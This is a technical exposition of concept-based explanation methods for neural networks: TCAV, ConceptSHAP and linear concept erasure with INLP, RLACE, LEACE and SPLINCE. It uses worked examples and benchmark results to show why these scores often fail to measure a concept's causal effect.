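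Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that TCAV can miss a concept when its effect depends on another concept. For example, the output *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂ is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present and 0 otherwise. Its slope for *x*₁ is 1 − 2*x*₂, which is +1 when the second concept is absent and −1 when it is present. If half the inputs with output 1 contain only the first concept and half contain only the second, the first concept's TCAV score is 0.5. The significance test then rejects the concept, even though adding or removing it always changes the output.

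The vector may also represent more than the concept. Men in LIBERTy's CV data have on average 0.4 levels more education than women, ignoring rounding. If the vector for gender points from the average woman's activations to the average man's, each step of 1 along gender also moves 0.4 along education, and the output rises by 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points. This equals the average total effect of gender, because gender has no confounders in this SCM. A classifier that isolated the gender coordinate would give 3, the direct effect. The analyst does not know which of these two effects the slope is closer to.

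Age confounds education, so if the layer also encodes experience, the vector for education will include some of the experience that comes from age. This mixture matches neither effect. Kim and colleagues saw similar mixing in image models. When they ranked images of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes.

A relative version of TCAV trains the classifier on two related concepts, such as dotted and striped textures, instead of on one concept and random pictures. Its vector runs from one value to another, as a change from *c* to *c′* requires. But the result is still a slope, and anything correlated with the difference between the two sets of pictures can still influence the vector.

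### ConceptSHAP: shares of recoverable accuracy

Yeh and colleagues introduced ConceptSHAP, which applies Shapley's rule to concepts instead of input features. The players are concept vectors, which their method discovers automatically. The value of a coalition is its completeness, which is how much of the model's accuracy can be recovered from those concepts alone.

To compute it, they reduce each input to its similarities to the concept vectors in the coalition and set low similarities to zero. A small network *g*, trained for this purpose, converts these numbers back into activations, and the rest of the explained model turns the activations into a prediction. For a coalition *S*, completeness is

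$$\eta(S) = \frac{\text{accuracy from the concepts in } S - \text{random accuracy}}{\text{accuracy of the full model} - \text{random accuracy}}$$

A concept's ConceptSHAP score is its Shapley share of the full concept set's completeness, η. The score handles the case where TCAV fails, in which the output depends on whether an odd number of *m* independent concepts is present. Any *m* − 1 of these concepts give completeness 0 and all *m* give 1, so each concept receives 1/*m*. But the score is a poor guide to the size of an effect. With ten concepts, each receives 0.1, although changing any one of them always flips the output.

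Yeh and colleagues' experiment on film reviews shows how much the scores can differ from causal effects. They found four concepts in a sentiment classifier with an accuracy of 0.9, and together the concepts had a completeness of 0.97. They then appended five phrases typical of one concept to every test review and measured the change in the average prediction, which was originally 0.516 (higher is more positive).

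| Concept | Typical words | ConceptSHAP score | Change in average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | −0.413 |
| 2 | not, even, doesn't | 0.306 | −0.152 |
| 3 | love, character, life | 0.174 | +0.078 |
| 4 | excellent, perfectly, wonderful | 0.141 | +0.162 |

All four scores are positive, although two concepts lower the prediction. The scores add up to only 0.90, when Shapley's rule requires 0.97. Concept 2 has the highest score but moves the prediction less than half as far as concept 1. The scores put three of the six pairs of concepts in the same order as the absolute changes, as expected by chance. This count is weak evidence, because appending phrases is a crude intervention and the absolute changes for concepts 2 and 4 differ by only 0.01. The explanation that Yeh and colleagues suggest for concept 2 matters more than the count. Concept 2 may help to identify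 mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses, which would raise recoverable accuracy without requiring a large effect on any review.

The scores do not show the sign of a concept's effect because they are defined in terms of accuracy. Swapping the two classes in both the model and the labels would reverse the sign of every effect but leave every accuracy, and so every score, unchanged. Yeh and colleagues also define a score for each class, but it measures how much a concept helps to recover correct predictions for inputs of that class, not how the class's probability would change if the concept changed.

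A concept can even score well without having any effect. Among Goyal and colleagues' bars, colour matched orientation 90% of the time, but the network did not use colour. Suppose that the classes are equally large, the network is always right, and its activations still encode colour. Then *g* can map "red" to activations typical of a horizontal bar, which gives the right answer 90% of the time. The completeness of colour is therefore (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Orientation has a completeness of 1, with or without colour. Averaging each concept's contribution over both orders of adding them gives colour (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4 and orientation (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.6. Colour receives 40% of the credit although its causal effect is zero, for much the same reason that conditional SHAP credits an unused copy of a feature.

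The same doubt applies to a result from Yeh and colleagues' experiment on animal photographs, where a grass texture scored highly for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. The network may react to grass, or grass may just predict which animals are in the picture.

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of completeness. Model completeness, the sense used here, means that the concepts contain enough information to recover the model's outputs. Attribution completeness means that the concepts' scores and a baseline add up to the output. The paper considers methods that encode a layer's activations as concepts and decode the concepts back into activations. It proves that the outputs stay close to the originals if the decoded activations do and the rest of the network does not greatly magnify small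 differences. How closely the scores and baseline add up to the output also depends on how curved the function from concepts to output is. When that function is linear apart from a constant, setting a concept to zero and multiplying its value by the slope give the same score, and the scores and baseline add up exactly to the output computed from the decoded activations.

This answers the objection that a slope is not a finite change, at least for a layer followed only by linear steps. The scores are still not total effects, because setting the gender coordinate to zero inside the CV model leaves the education coordinate unchanged, whereas in LIBERTy's SCM a change of gender can change education. And even when the scores add up, a vector that mixes gender with education gives a score that mixes them too.

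### How the benchmarks adapted the two methods

Scoring an explainer on CEBaB requires a vector for each review, with one entry per star rating. Neither TCAV nor ConceptSHAP produces one, so Abraham and colleagues changed both. For TCAV, they used the slope for each class instead of the share of positive slopes, an option Kim and colleagues had mentioned, and applied tanh to bring it into the range of differences between probabilities, −1 to 1. For ConceptSHAP, they replaced accuracy in the value function with the predicted class probabilities for the review, so the shares can be negative. They also replaced the automatic search for concepts with TCAV-style vectors trained on CEBaB's labels for food, service, ambiance and noise. With these vectors, completeness was above 0.9 for every model, so the four concepts contained most of the information behind the models' predictions.

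The new vectors fit the task badly, though. Abraham and colleagues trained each classifier to separate reviews that mention an aspect, favourably or not, from reviews that don't. The vector for food therefore represents whether a review mentions food, and it isn't trained to distinguish good food from bad.

The adapted methods also do not take the concept's new value as an input. In a review that does not mention food, adding praise for it raises BERT's predicted rating by 0.82 stars on average, and adding criticism lowers it by 1.00. Each method returns the same vector for both changes. If the two true effects point in exactly opposite directions, the cosine distances from any one estimate to the two effects add up to 2, so their mean is 1, the same as for a random guess.

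ConceptSHAP also has a problem with signs. Abraham and colleagues' formula subtracts the output without the concept from the output with it, so for a review that complains about the food, the share should point towards low ratings. But removing the complaint or replacing it with praise would normally raise the rating, so the unmodified share points away from the effect it is supposed to estimate. Abraham and colleagues left open why both methods had trouble beating random guesses on cosine distance. These features of the adaptation are probably part of the reason.

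CEBaB had to adapt the original scores because they cannot be compared with individual effects, but its version is a poor test of what Kim, Yeh and their colleagues claimed. It leaves out Yeh and colleagues' concept discovery and evaluates both methods on a change without giving them its target, which the matching baseline does receive. A more favourable adaptation of TCAV would train the vector on positive against negative reviews, as relative TCAV does, and multiply the slope by the distance between the two groups along that vector. This would supply the direction and scale of the change, but both methods would still lack any control for confounders. CEBaB does test whether the adapted scores can be used to estimate a concept's effect on a particular review, and its negative result is informative for that purpose.

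In LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues also ran ConceptSHAP on fixed TCAV vectors, following CEBaB's protocol, but used it only to rank concepts over a whole dataset, which is closer to what Yeh and colleagues designed it for. Order-faithfulness for whole populations uses absolute effects, so ConceptSHAP did not have to get the direction or the scale right. Because the method needs access to activations, Toker and colleagues applied it only to the three models they had fine-tuned (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5), and not to GPT-4o or Llama-3.1.

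The concept vectors remain a weak point. Toker and colleagues describe them as separating examples that contain a concept from examples that do not. This makes sense for a symptom such as dizziness but is less clear for race, which has four values in the workplace-violence data and is never absent. They restricted LEACE to the disease data for this reason, yet they also ran ConceptSHAP on the workplace-violence interviews.

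## How LEACE removes a concept from a model's internal vectors

Concept erasure, unlike TCAV and ConceptSHAP, removes a concept from a model's activations and measures how the output changes. In LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues average a model's activations over the words of a text and edit the average with LEACE (LEAst-squares Concept Erasure). They take the resulting change in the model's predictions as the concept's effect.

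LEACE followed several earlier erasers, and a vector with two coordinates is enough to show how they differ. Suppose a concept *z*, such as gender, is +1 or −1 with equal odds, and

$$x_1 = z + e_1 \qquad x_2 = e_1 + e_2$$

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are independent noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. Only *x*₁ contains the concept, but the shared noise *e*₁ makes the two coordinates correlated. The covariance matrix of the vector, and its covariance with the concept, are

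$$\Sigma_{XX} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \Sigma_{XZ} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

### Earlier erasers: INLP and RLACE

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the vectors.
2. Project the vectors onto the classifier's null space, which consists of the directions that do not affect its output.
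3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

They tested it on GloVe, a set of fixed vectors for English words, using words with male or female associations. At first, a linear classifier could tell the two groups apart perfectly. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

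For a concept with two values, each round removes one dimension, and some of what it removes may be unrelated to the concept. In the example, a least-squares classifier for *z* has weights proportional to (2, −1). The weight on *x*₂ is negative because subtracting some of *x*₂ cancels part of the noise in *x*₁. Removing this direction leaves only the combination *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ = *z* + 3*e*₁ + 2*e*₂, which still correlates with *z*. A second round removes that too, so nothing of the vector is left, even though *x*₂ was independent of the concept from the start.

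Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, framed the task as a game between a projection and a linear predictor. The projection removes at most *k* dimensions to make the concept as hard to predict as possible, while the predictor is fitted to recover the concept as well as possible from what remains. With least-squares prediction and a single concept, the solution removes the direction of Σ_XZ. In the example this leaves (0, *x*₂), which no longer contains the concept. They found no formula for classification, so their algorithm, RLACE, alternates gradient steps on the projection and the predictor.

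"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" compares RLACE with INLP on BERT's vectors for short online biographies. A linear classifier could predict a person's gender from these vectors with 99.3% accuracy. After RLACE removed one dimension, accuracy was 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% that comes from always guessing the more common gender. INLP had to remove about 100 dimensions to achieve the same. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 79.1% to 78.9% with RLACE and to 71.9% with INLP.

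An even simpler method, which also needs only one projection, removes the direction between the mean vectors of the two classes. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022), this method hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

### Linear guardedness

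Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explained why the difference in means is the right thing to remove. They say that vectors *X* linearly guard a concept *Z* if no linear predictor *b* + *WX* has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, whichever convex loss function one uses. (Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is convex.) They proved that three conditions are equivalent:

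- *X* linearly guards *Z*.
- Every class has the same mean vector, so 𝔼[*X* | *Z* = *j*] = 𝔼[*X*] for every class *j*.
- Every coordinate of *X* has zero covariance with *Z*.

Equal class means are sufficient to prevent any linear predictor from beating the best constant one. A linear predictor's average score over a class is its score for the class's mean vector, so if all classes have the same mean, they also have the same average score. Because the loss is convex, the predictor's average loss over each class is at least the loss at that average score (Jensen's inequality). A constant predictor that always returns this score therefore does at least as well.

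Equal means are also necessary. If class *j* has a different mean from the other classes, we can improve on the best constant predictor by making its score for class *j* rise slightly in the direction from the other classes' mean to the mean of class *j*. With cross-entropy, the expected loss has a negative slope with respect to the size of this change, so a small enough change lowers the loss.

The condition on covariance follows from a short calculation. If *Z*ⱼ is 1 for members of class *j* and 0 for everyone else, then

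$$\text{Cov}(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z=j)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid Z=j] - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\big)$$

This is zero for every coordinate and class exactly when all the class means equal the overall mean.

Because the definition uses loss, a linear classifier can still be more accurate than chance. Suppose a coordinate is 1 for 90% of men and −9 for the rest, and −1 for 90% of women and 9 for the rest. Both means are 0, so the coordinate linearly guards gender, and a logistic regression trained on it would return a constant. Yet classifying positive values as male and negative values as female is right 90% of the time. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, similarly note that a linear score can rank members of two classes better than chance even when the classes have equal means.

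### The LEACE formula

An eraser of the form *r*(*x*) = *Px* + *b* produces vectors whose covariance with the concept is *P*Σ_XZ. It therefore guards the concept exactly when this product is zero. Many matrices satisfy that condition, including the zero matrix, which deletes everything. LEACE is the one that also minimises the mean squared distance between the original and the edited vector:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]), \qquad W = (\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}$$

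Here ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse whenever one exists, and Π is the orthogonal projection onto the columns of *W*Σ_XZ. Applied to the vector (3, 2) from the example, the formula takes five steps:

1. **Centre.** Subtract the mean vector. It is zero here, so this leaves (3, 2).
2. **Whiten.** Multiply by *W*, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. The result is (1.94, 0.94).
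3. **Project.** Keep only the part that lies in the direction of the concept's covariance, which is (1.58, −0.42).
4. **Unwhiten.** Multiply by *W*⁺ to return to the original coordinates. This gives (2, 0).
5. **Subtract.** Take this from the original vector, which leaves (1, 2).

LEACE maps (*x*₁, *x*₂) to (*x*₂/2, *x*₂). Both new coordinates are multiples of *e*₁ + *e*₂, which is independent of *z*, so their covariance with the concept is zero, as required.

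We can also find this map without the formula. The condition *P*Σ_XZ = 0 makes the first column of *P* zero, so each new coordinate must be a multiple of *x*₂. The second coordinate is already *x*₂, so it can stay the same. The first becomes ½*x*₂, the multiple of *x*₂ closest to *x*₁ in mean square. The ½ is the slope from regressing *x*₁ on *x*₂, which is their covariance divided by the variance of *x*₂. In general, LEACE replaces each coordinate with its best linear prediction from the combinations of coordinates that do not covary with the concept.

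This is also why the projection is oblique. An orthogonal projection moves each point at a right angle to the target line, to the nearest point on it. In the example, the condition on *P* requires the move to be horizontal, so an orthogonal projection must end on the vertical axis, at (0, *x*₂). LEACE also moves points horizontally, but it stops at the line *x*₁ = *x*₂/2, which moves them less on average. It changes the first coordinate by *z* + (*e*₁ − *e*₂)/2, which has a mean square of 1.5, while the orthogonal projection changes it by *x*₁, which has a mean square of 2.

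When the vectors already have mean zero and uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, whitening leaves them unchanged and the two projections are the same. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) used this to show that projecting out the difference in means, a common way to suppress a concept in generative models, is a special case of LEACE.

### What "smallest edit" means

Belrose and colleagues proved that LEACE minimises the mean squared edit among affine maps, which apply the same matrix and constant to every vector. This holds for every measure of length that comes from an inner product, so giving some coordinates more weight than others would not change the best map. If each input's label is available, their Oracle LEACE variant can make a smaller edit by subtracting the part of each vector that a regression on its label predicts. In the example, it returns (*x*₁ −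 *z*, *x*₂), with a mean squared edit of 1 instead of 1.5.

LEACE makes the smallest edit that removes all linear information about the concept, but this edit can be large even when there is little such information. If *x*₁ were 0.01*z* + *e*₁, the concept would account for a tiny part of the first coordinate, but LEACE would still map the vector to (*x*₂/2, *x*₂), because the formula depends on the direction of the covariance with the concept and not on its size. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which the concept is a vector of continuous values. When the matrix of covariances between the concept and the activations is invertible, only *P* = 0 satisfies the condition, so even the smallest permissible edit erases all variation in the activations, however weak the covariances are.

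For a concept with *k* classes, LEACE removes at most *k* − 1 dimensions. On BERT's vectors for biographies, it removed one dimension and reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to chance. It was around a hundred times faster than RLACE because it needs only means and covariances. This speed makes it useful inside other methods. For example, *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) uses LEACE to measure how much harder it is to predict one concept after erasing another.

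### Erasing a concept at every layer

Belrose and colleagues first used LEACE to repeat an experiment by Elazar and colleagues on how BERT uses parts of speech, such as noun and verb, to fill in missing words. They erased the part of speech from one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, yet a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of tags. BERT's accuracy fell most at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. An analyst using INLP would therefore have placed the effect in a different part of the network. INLP also removed so many dimensions that its effect is hard to attribute to parts of speech.

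Erasing a concept from one layer may not be enough, because later layers can turn nonlinear traces of it back into linear ones. Concept scrubbing therefore applies LEACE at every layer. It fits an eraser to the first layer's activations, applies it, and passes the edited activations to the next layer, where it repeats the process. Erasers fitted to the unedited model could fail to remove the concept when applied together, because each edit changes the activations that all later layers receive.

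An oblique projection can also lengthen a vector, as when LEACE maps (0, 2) to (1, 2) in the example. In early scrubbing runs, activations at certain layers of some models grew until the model stopped producing valid numbers. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing LEACE's matrix with an orthogonal projection whenever the edit would have increased the total variance. The mixture still guards the concept because both matrices give zero when multiplied by Σ_XZ.

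In the 2023 paper "LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form", researchers used scrubbing to test how much language models relied on parts of speech. They tested three sizes of Meta's LLaMA and four of Pythia, a model family from the research group EleutherAI. For each family, they fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens (words or word fragments) similar to its training data, with part-of-speech tags from an automatic tagger, and measured the loss on another 4.2 million.

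LEACE was compared with three baselines. Random erasure removes a random subspace with the same number of dimensions as the concept's subspace. SAL (spectral attribute removal) removes the same linear information as LEACE but uses an orthogonal projection. The unigram baseline predicts each token from its overall frequency alone. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

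| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Random erasure | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 3.44 | 4.17 | 4.69 |
| Unigram baseline | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

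Belrose and colleagues took this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. Random erasure had almost no effect, so losing 17 dimensions cannot by itself explain the damage. Although SAL and LEACE remove the same linear information, SAL did more damage in all seven models. Belrose and colleagues attribute the difference to other useful information that SAL destroys, and note that using only SAL would have led them to overestimate the effect of parts of speech.

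LEACE's figures may be too high for a similar reason. Three of the four scrubbed Pythia models did worse than the unigram baseline, which ignores context. A model that had lost only its knowledge of parts of speech should beat that baseline, because it could still use the rest of the context. Some of the increase is probably because the edited activations are unlike any the model received in training. The experiment is evidence that something in those 17 dimensions matters a great deal, but it doesn't reliably measure how much parts of speech matter. Belrose and colleagues called for tests on much narrower concepts, with checks on whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

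### The limits of the guarantee

The proof applies to linear predictors on the distribution used to fit the eraser. In practice the analyst estimates the means and covariances from a sample, so the class means will still differ slightly on new data. A test by He and colleagues measured how well classifiers could detect attributes in photographs of faces after LEACE, using vectors from four image models and 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random face with the attribute above a random face without it, which is 0.5 by chance. On the data used for fitting, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new faces, linear classifiers scored between 0.538 and 0.554 on average, depending on the image model, while small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903. When the concept's signal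 is strong, the squared difference in means that remains on new data grows with the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples, so long vectors need large samples.

The guarantee also holds only for the population as a whole. Suppose 90% of women and 10% of men in a dataset are nurses, everyone else is a surgeon, and a linear score averages 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons of either gender. Women then average 0.9 and men 0.1, and LEACE has to make these averages equal. If the score still separates nurses from surgeons by one point within each gender, women must now average 0.8 points lower than men in the same profession. He et al. proved that when a binary concept and a binary task are associated, vectors that carry linear information about the task but none about the concept across the whole population must carry linear information about the concept within at least one of the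 task's classes.

This may help explain a result on the biographies. Belrose and colleagues compared how often a classifier correctly identified the profession of women and men in the same profession. Erasing gender reduced the gap between them from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier on the erased vectors. He and colleagues propose a variant of LEACE that equalises the means within each class of the task instead, but this leaves gender predictable across the population as a whole.

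LEACE also does not guarantee that other information a model needs will be preserved. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) points out that the method keeps the edit small but does not assume that the model can still perform an unrelated task afterward. In the two-coordinate example, a model that used *e*₁ could recover it only imperfectly from the original vector, and would have even less information about it after the edit, because only the sum *e*₁ + *e*₂ remains.

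Finally, the theorem covers only a single linear predictor applied directly to the erased vectors. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that a second classifier can recover the erased concept from the outputs of a multiclass classifier, even though both are linear apart from the conversion of scores into probabilities. The layers after an edit in a language model contain many nonlinear steps, so linear guardedness does not ensure that the model has stopped using the concept.

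## Why erasing a concept does not measure its effect

An erasure explainer runs the model twice on the same text, once normally and once with the concept removed from its activations, and reports the first output minus the second. Elazar and colleagues introduced this idea in 2021 as amnesic probing, using INLP to remove properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations. They took the resulting change in BERT's predictions as a sign of how much the predictions depended on those properties. LIBERTy's erasure explainer uses LEACE to remove the concept. But a concept's causal effect is the difference between the model's outputs for two values of the concept, and an erased vector does not correspond to either value.

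### Erasure moves a vector to the average

Suppose a share *p* of inputs have a concept, and the model's output *f* is linear in the activations. Let μ₁ be the mean vector of the inputs with the concept, μ₀ the mean of those without it, and μ = *p*μ₁ + (1 − *p*)μ₀ the overall mean. LEACE gives both groups the mean μ, so the average output before erasure minus the average output after it is

$$f(\mu_1) - f(\mu) = (1-p)\,D \qquad f(\mu_0) - f(\mu) = -p\,D$$

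for the two groups, where *D* = *f*(μ₁) − *f*(μ₀). If the concept has no confounders, *D* is its average total effect. Once the sign is reversed to match the direction of the change, the score is therefore 1 − *p* of the effect for inputs that have the concept and *p* of it for inputs that don't. A marginal SHAP value for a binary input contains the same factors, because it also compares an input with the average.

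Erasure can rank concepts in the wrong order because its scores depend on how common each concept is. Suppose one symptom occurs in 10% of patients and raises a diagnosis score by 0.30, while another occurs in 50% and raises it by 0.20. For patients with neither symptom, erasure changes the score by an average of 0.03 for the first symptom and 0.10 for the second. The second symptom therefore appears more than three times as important, even though its effect is smaller.

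An analyst who knows *p* could divide by the right factor, but this would only recover *D*, which is Goyal and colleagues' ConExp. *D* includes the influence of any confounder, and the analyst can compute it without editing any vectors.

For a single input, the score also contains noise. In the two-coordinate example from the previous section, *z* is +1 or −1 with equal odds, *x*₁ = *z* + *e*₁ and *x*₂ = *e*₁ + *e*₂, and LEACE replaces (*x*₁, *x*₂) with (*x*₂/2, *x*₂). If the model's output is *x*₁, flipping *z* changes it by 2 for every input. The erasure score is

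$$x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 = z + \tfrac{1}{2}e_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}e_2$$

The score averages half the effect, as the formula predicts for *p* = ½, but its noise terms are unrelated to the concept. If they are normally distributed, about 8% of inputs get a score with the wrong sign. For example, the input with *z* = 1, *e*₁ = 0 and *e*₂ = 2 has the vector (1, 2), which LEACE leaves unchanged, so its score is 0, although flipping the concept would change the output by 2.

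Even without this noise, erasing a concept would not give individual effects. If the CV model has one coordinate for education and one for gender, and half the applicants are men, *D* is 7 points, the average total effect of gender. LEACE can identify gender without noise here because gender is itself a coordinate. Erasing it raises every woman's score by 3.5 points, and doubling this gives *D*. But in the original example, one woman would have scored 13 points more as a man, and the other 3 points more.

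### Whether LEACE needs an "absent" value

Toker and colleagues restricted LEACE to LIBERTy's disease data because, they write, it assumes that a value of 0 means the concept is absent.

LEACE's mathematics does not assume that a concept has a value meaning "absent". The method depends on the concept only through the directions in which the activations covary with it. Swapping the codes for men and women reverses the sign of that covariance, but it still lies along the same line, so the edit does not change. With more than two classes, the theorem treats them all alike. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased gender and part of speech, neither of which has an absent value, and they note that the method also works for concepts with continuous values.

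Even when a concept can be absent, as a symptom can, LEACE does not generally produce a representation of its absence. If 10% of patients have a headache, erasure moves the average representation of patients with a headache 90% of the way to the average for those without one, and moves the average for those without one 10% of the way in the other direction. Erasure therefore approximates removing the symptom only when the symptom is rare and the patient has it.

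Toker and colleagues' restriction reflects a real limitation of erasure, which has no target value. If an applicant's race could change to any of three other values, LEACE gives one score for all three changes. But a symptom has a milder form of the same problem, since its score depends on how common the symptom is.

### Correlated concepts disappear too

Erasing one concept can also remove information about others that are correlated with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that INLP can do this even under ideal conditions, where the concept has its own coordinates and these are enough to predict it perfectly.

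An example with four points illustrates the argument. The first coordinate represents the concept and the second represents the task, and the sign of each coordinate gives its label. The labels agree for 80% of inputs, with 40% at (1, 1) and 40% at (−1, −1). They disagree for the other 20%, with 10% at (3, −1) and 10% at (−3, 1). The model outputs the second coordinate, which does not change when the concept changes, so the concept's effect on the output is zero.

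Kumar and colleagues assume that the first classifier INLP trains is a probe that maximises its margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest examples. A probe that uses only the concept coordinate makes no errors and has a margin of 1. One that weights both coordinates equally also makes no errors, but its margin is 1.41, so training selects it. Projecting out this probe's direction moves (1, 1) to (0, 0), which lowers the model's output from 1 to 0. Under amnesic probing, this drop would count as evidence that the model used the concept.

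LEACE has the same problem, even though it needs no probe. The average output is 0.6 for inputs with a positive concept value and −0.6 for the others, only because the concept and the task are correlated. LEACE has to make these averages equal, so it lowers the output from 1 to 0.4 at (1, 1) and from −1 to −1.6 at (3, −1). Both inputs therefore receive a score of 0.6, even though the concept has no effect.

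Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers that they had trained not to use a concept, by giving them only training examples with the same value of it. The tasks and concepts were:

- whether one sentence contradicts another, with negation words as the concept
- whether a tweet mentions another user, with the author's gender as the concept
- whether a tweet is positive or negative, with the author's race as the concept
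- whether an artificial text contains a number word, with its length as the concept

They varied how often the task and concept labels agreed in the data given to INLP, from 50% (no correlation) up, and kept the task classifier fixed. Since the classifiers did not use the concept, removing it should have made no difference to accuracy. On the artificial texts, accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%) at every level of correlation, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. On the contradiction task, it fell to chance at every level except zero correlation, and on the tweets it dropped below 60% whenever the labels were correlated.

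These collapses came after many rounds of INLP, so we can't infer much about LEACE from their size, because LEACE removes only one dimension for a binary concept. The role of correlation is more relevant to LEACE, since the four-point example shows that correlation can also make LEACE's estimates wrong.

Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. The experimenters could change the length of the artificial texts directly and measure how the prediction responded. With labels that agreed 80% of the time, at the point where INLP began to reduce accuracy, changing the length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. This was more than before any erasure, because the projection had mixed length into the coordinates that the classifier used.

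Removing a correlated concept is sometimes correct. When LEACE erases gender from the CV model, it also removes the average difference in education between men and women. Education is a mediator, so the total effect of gender should include that difference, but the direct effect should not. When the analyst erases education, LEACE also removes some of the experience that comes from age. Age is a confounder, so neither the total nor the direct effect of education should include that experience. LEACE uses only means and covariances, which do not distinguish a mediator from a confounder.

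### Protecting what should stay

One remedy is to specify which information the erasure should preserve. CausaLM, which Feder and colleagues proposed in 2021, trains the language model further instead of projecting its activations. One training objective makes the chosen concept hard to predict, while another keeps a chosen confounder easy to predict. CausaLM then compares the outputs based on the original and new representations. An analyst estimating the effect of education could protect age group this way.

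Removing the concept conflicts with preserving the confounder when the two are correlated. If age group can be predicted from the new representation, education can too, to some extent, because older applicants have more education. CausaLM also requires the analyst to know which confounders to protect. It still compares a text with a version that has no value for the concept, so it does not supply a target value.

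Kumar and colleagues' results also raise doubts about this kind of adversarial training, although they did not test CausaLM itself. They proved that the training can favour a representation that still contains the concept, because the concept's features help separate the task's classes by a wider margin. In their experiments, the training reduced but did not eliminate reliance on negation words, and it made no significant difference on the other three datasets.

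Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, added protection to LEACE itself. Their method, SPLINCE (also spelled SPLICE), looks for the smallest linear edit *P* that meets two conditions:

$$P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0 \qquad P\,\Sigma_{XY} = \Sigma_{XY}$$

The first is LEACE's condition for removing the concept *Z*. The second leaves the activations' covariance with a task label *Y* unchanged.

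They also proved that the second condition makes no difference if one retrains a linear classifier on the edited vectors without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Any two projections that remove the same directions then lead to the same predictions. But an explainer must not change the model it explains, so the choice of projection can matter.

Holstege and colleagues tested this on the last layer of three Llama models, with prompts such as "the plumber wanted that". They measured how the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word depended on the profession's stereotypical association with men, which is high for "plumber" and low for "nurse", and on the gender in the word's meaning, as in "waiter" and "waitress". They erased the stereotypical association and, with SPLINCE, protected the gender in the word's meaning. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" multiply when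 a property rises by one unit, so 1 means no influence.

| Model | Stereotype: original | LEACE | SPLINCE | Meaning: original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods nearly eliminated the influence of stereotypes. LEACE also weakened the influence of meaning, as one would expect if it removes correlated information. SPLINCE kept that influence stronger than LEACE did, but the factor still rose by more than half in the two Llama 2 models and fell by almost a third in Llama 3. Preserving a covariance therefore does not necessarily preserve behaviour, and a change in output after SPLINCE may partly reflect a change in how the model responds to the protected property. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge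 that protecting the covariance can distort the activations and that the method sometimes fails in middle layers.

For a linear output, SPLINCE also leaves the average erasure score unchanged. All erasers that keep the overall mean and give both groups that mean change a given group's average output by the same amount. In the four-point example, SPLINCE with the task protected lowers the output from 1 to 0.625 at (1, 1) and from −1 to −2.5 at (3, −1). The average drop, weighted by how common the two inputs are, is still 0.6.

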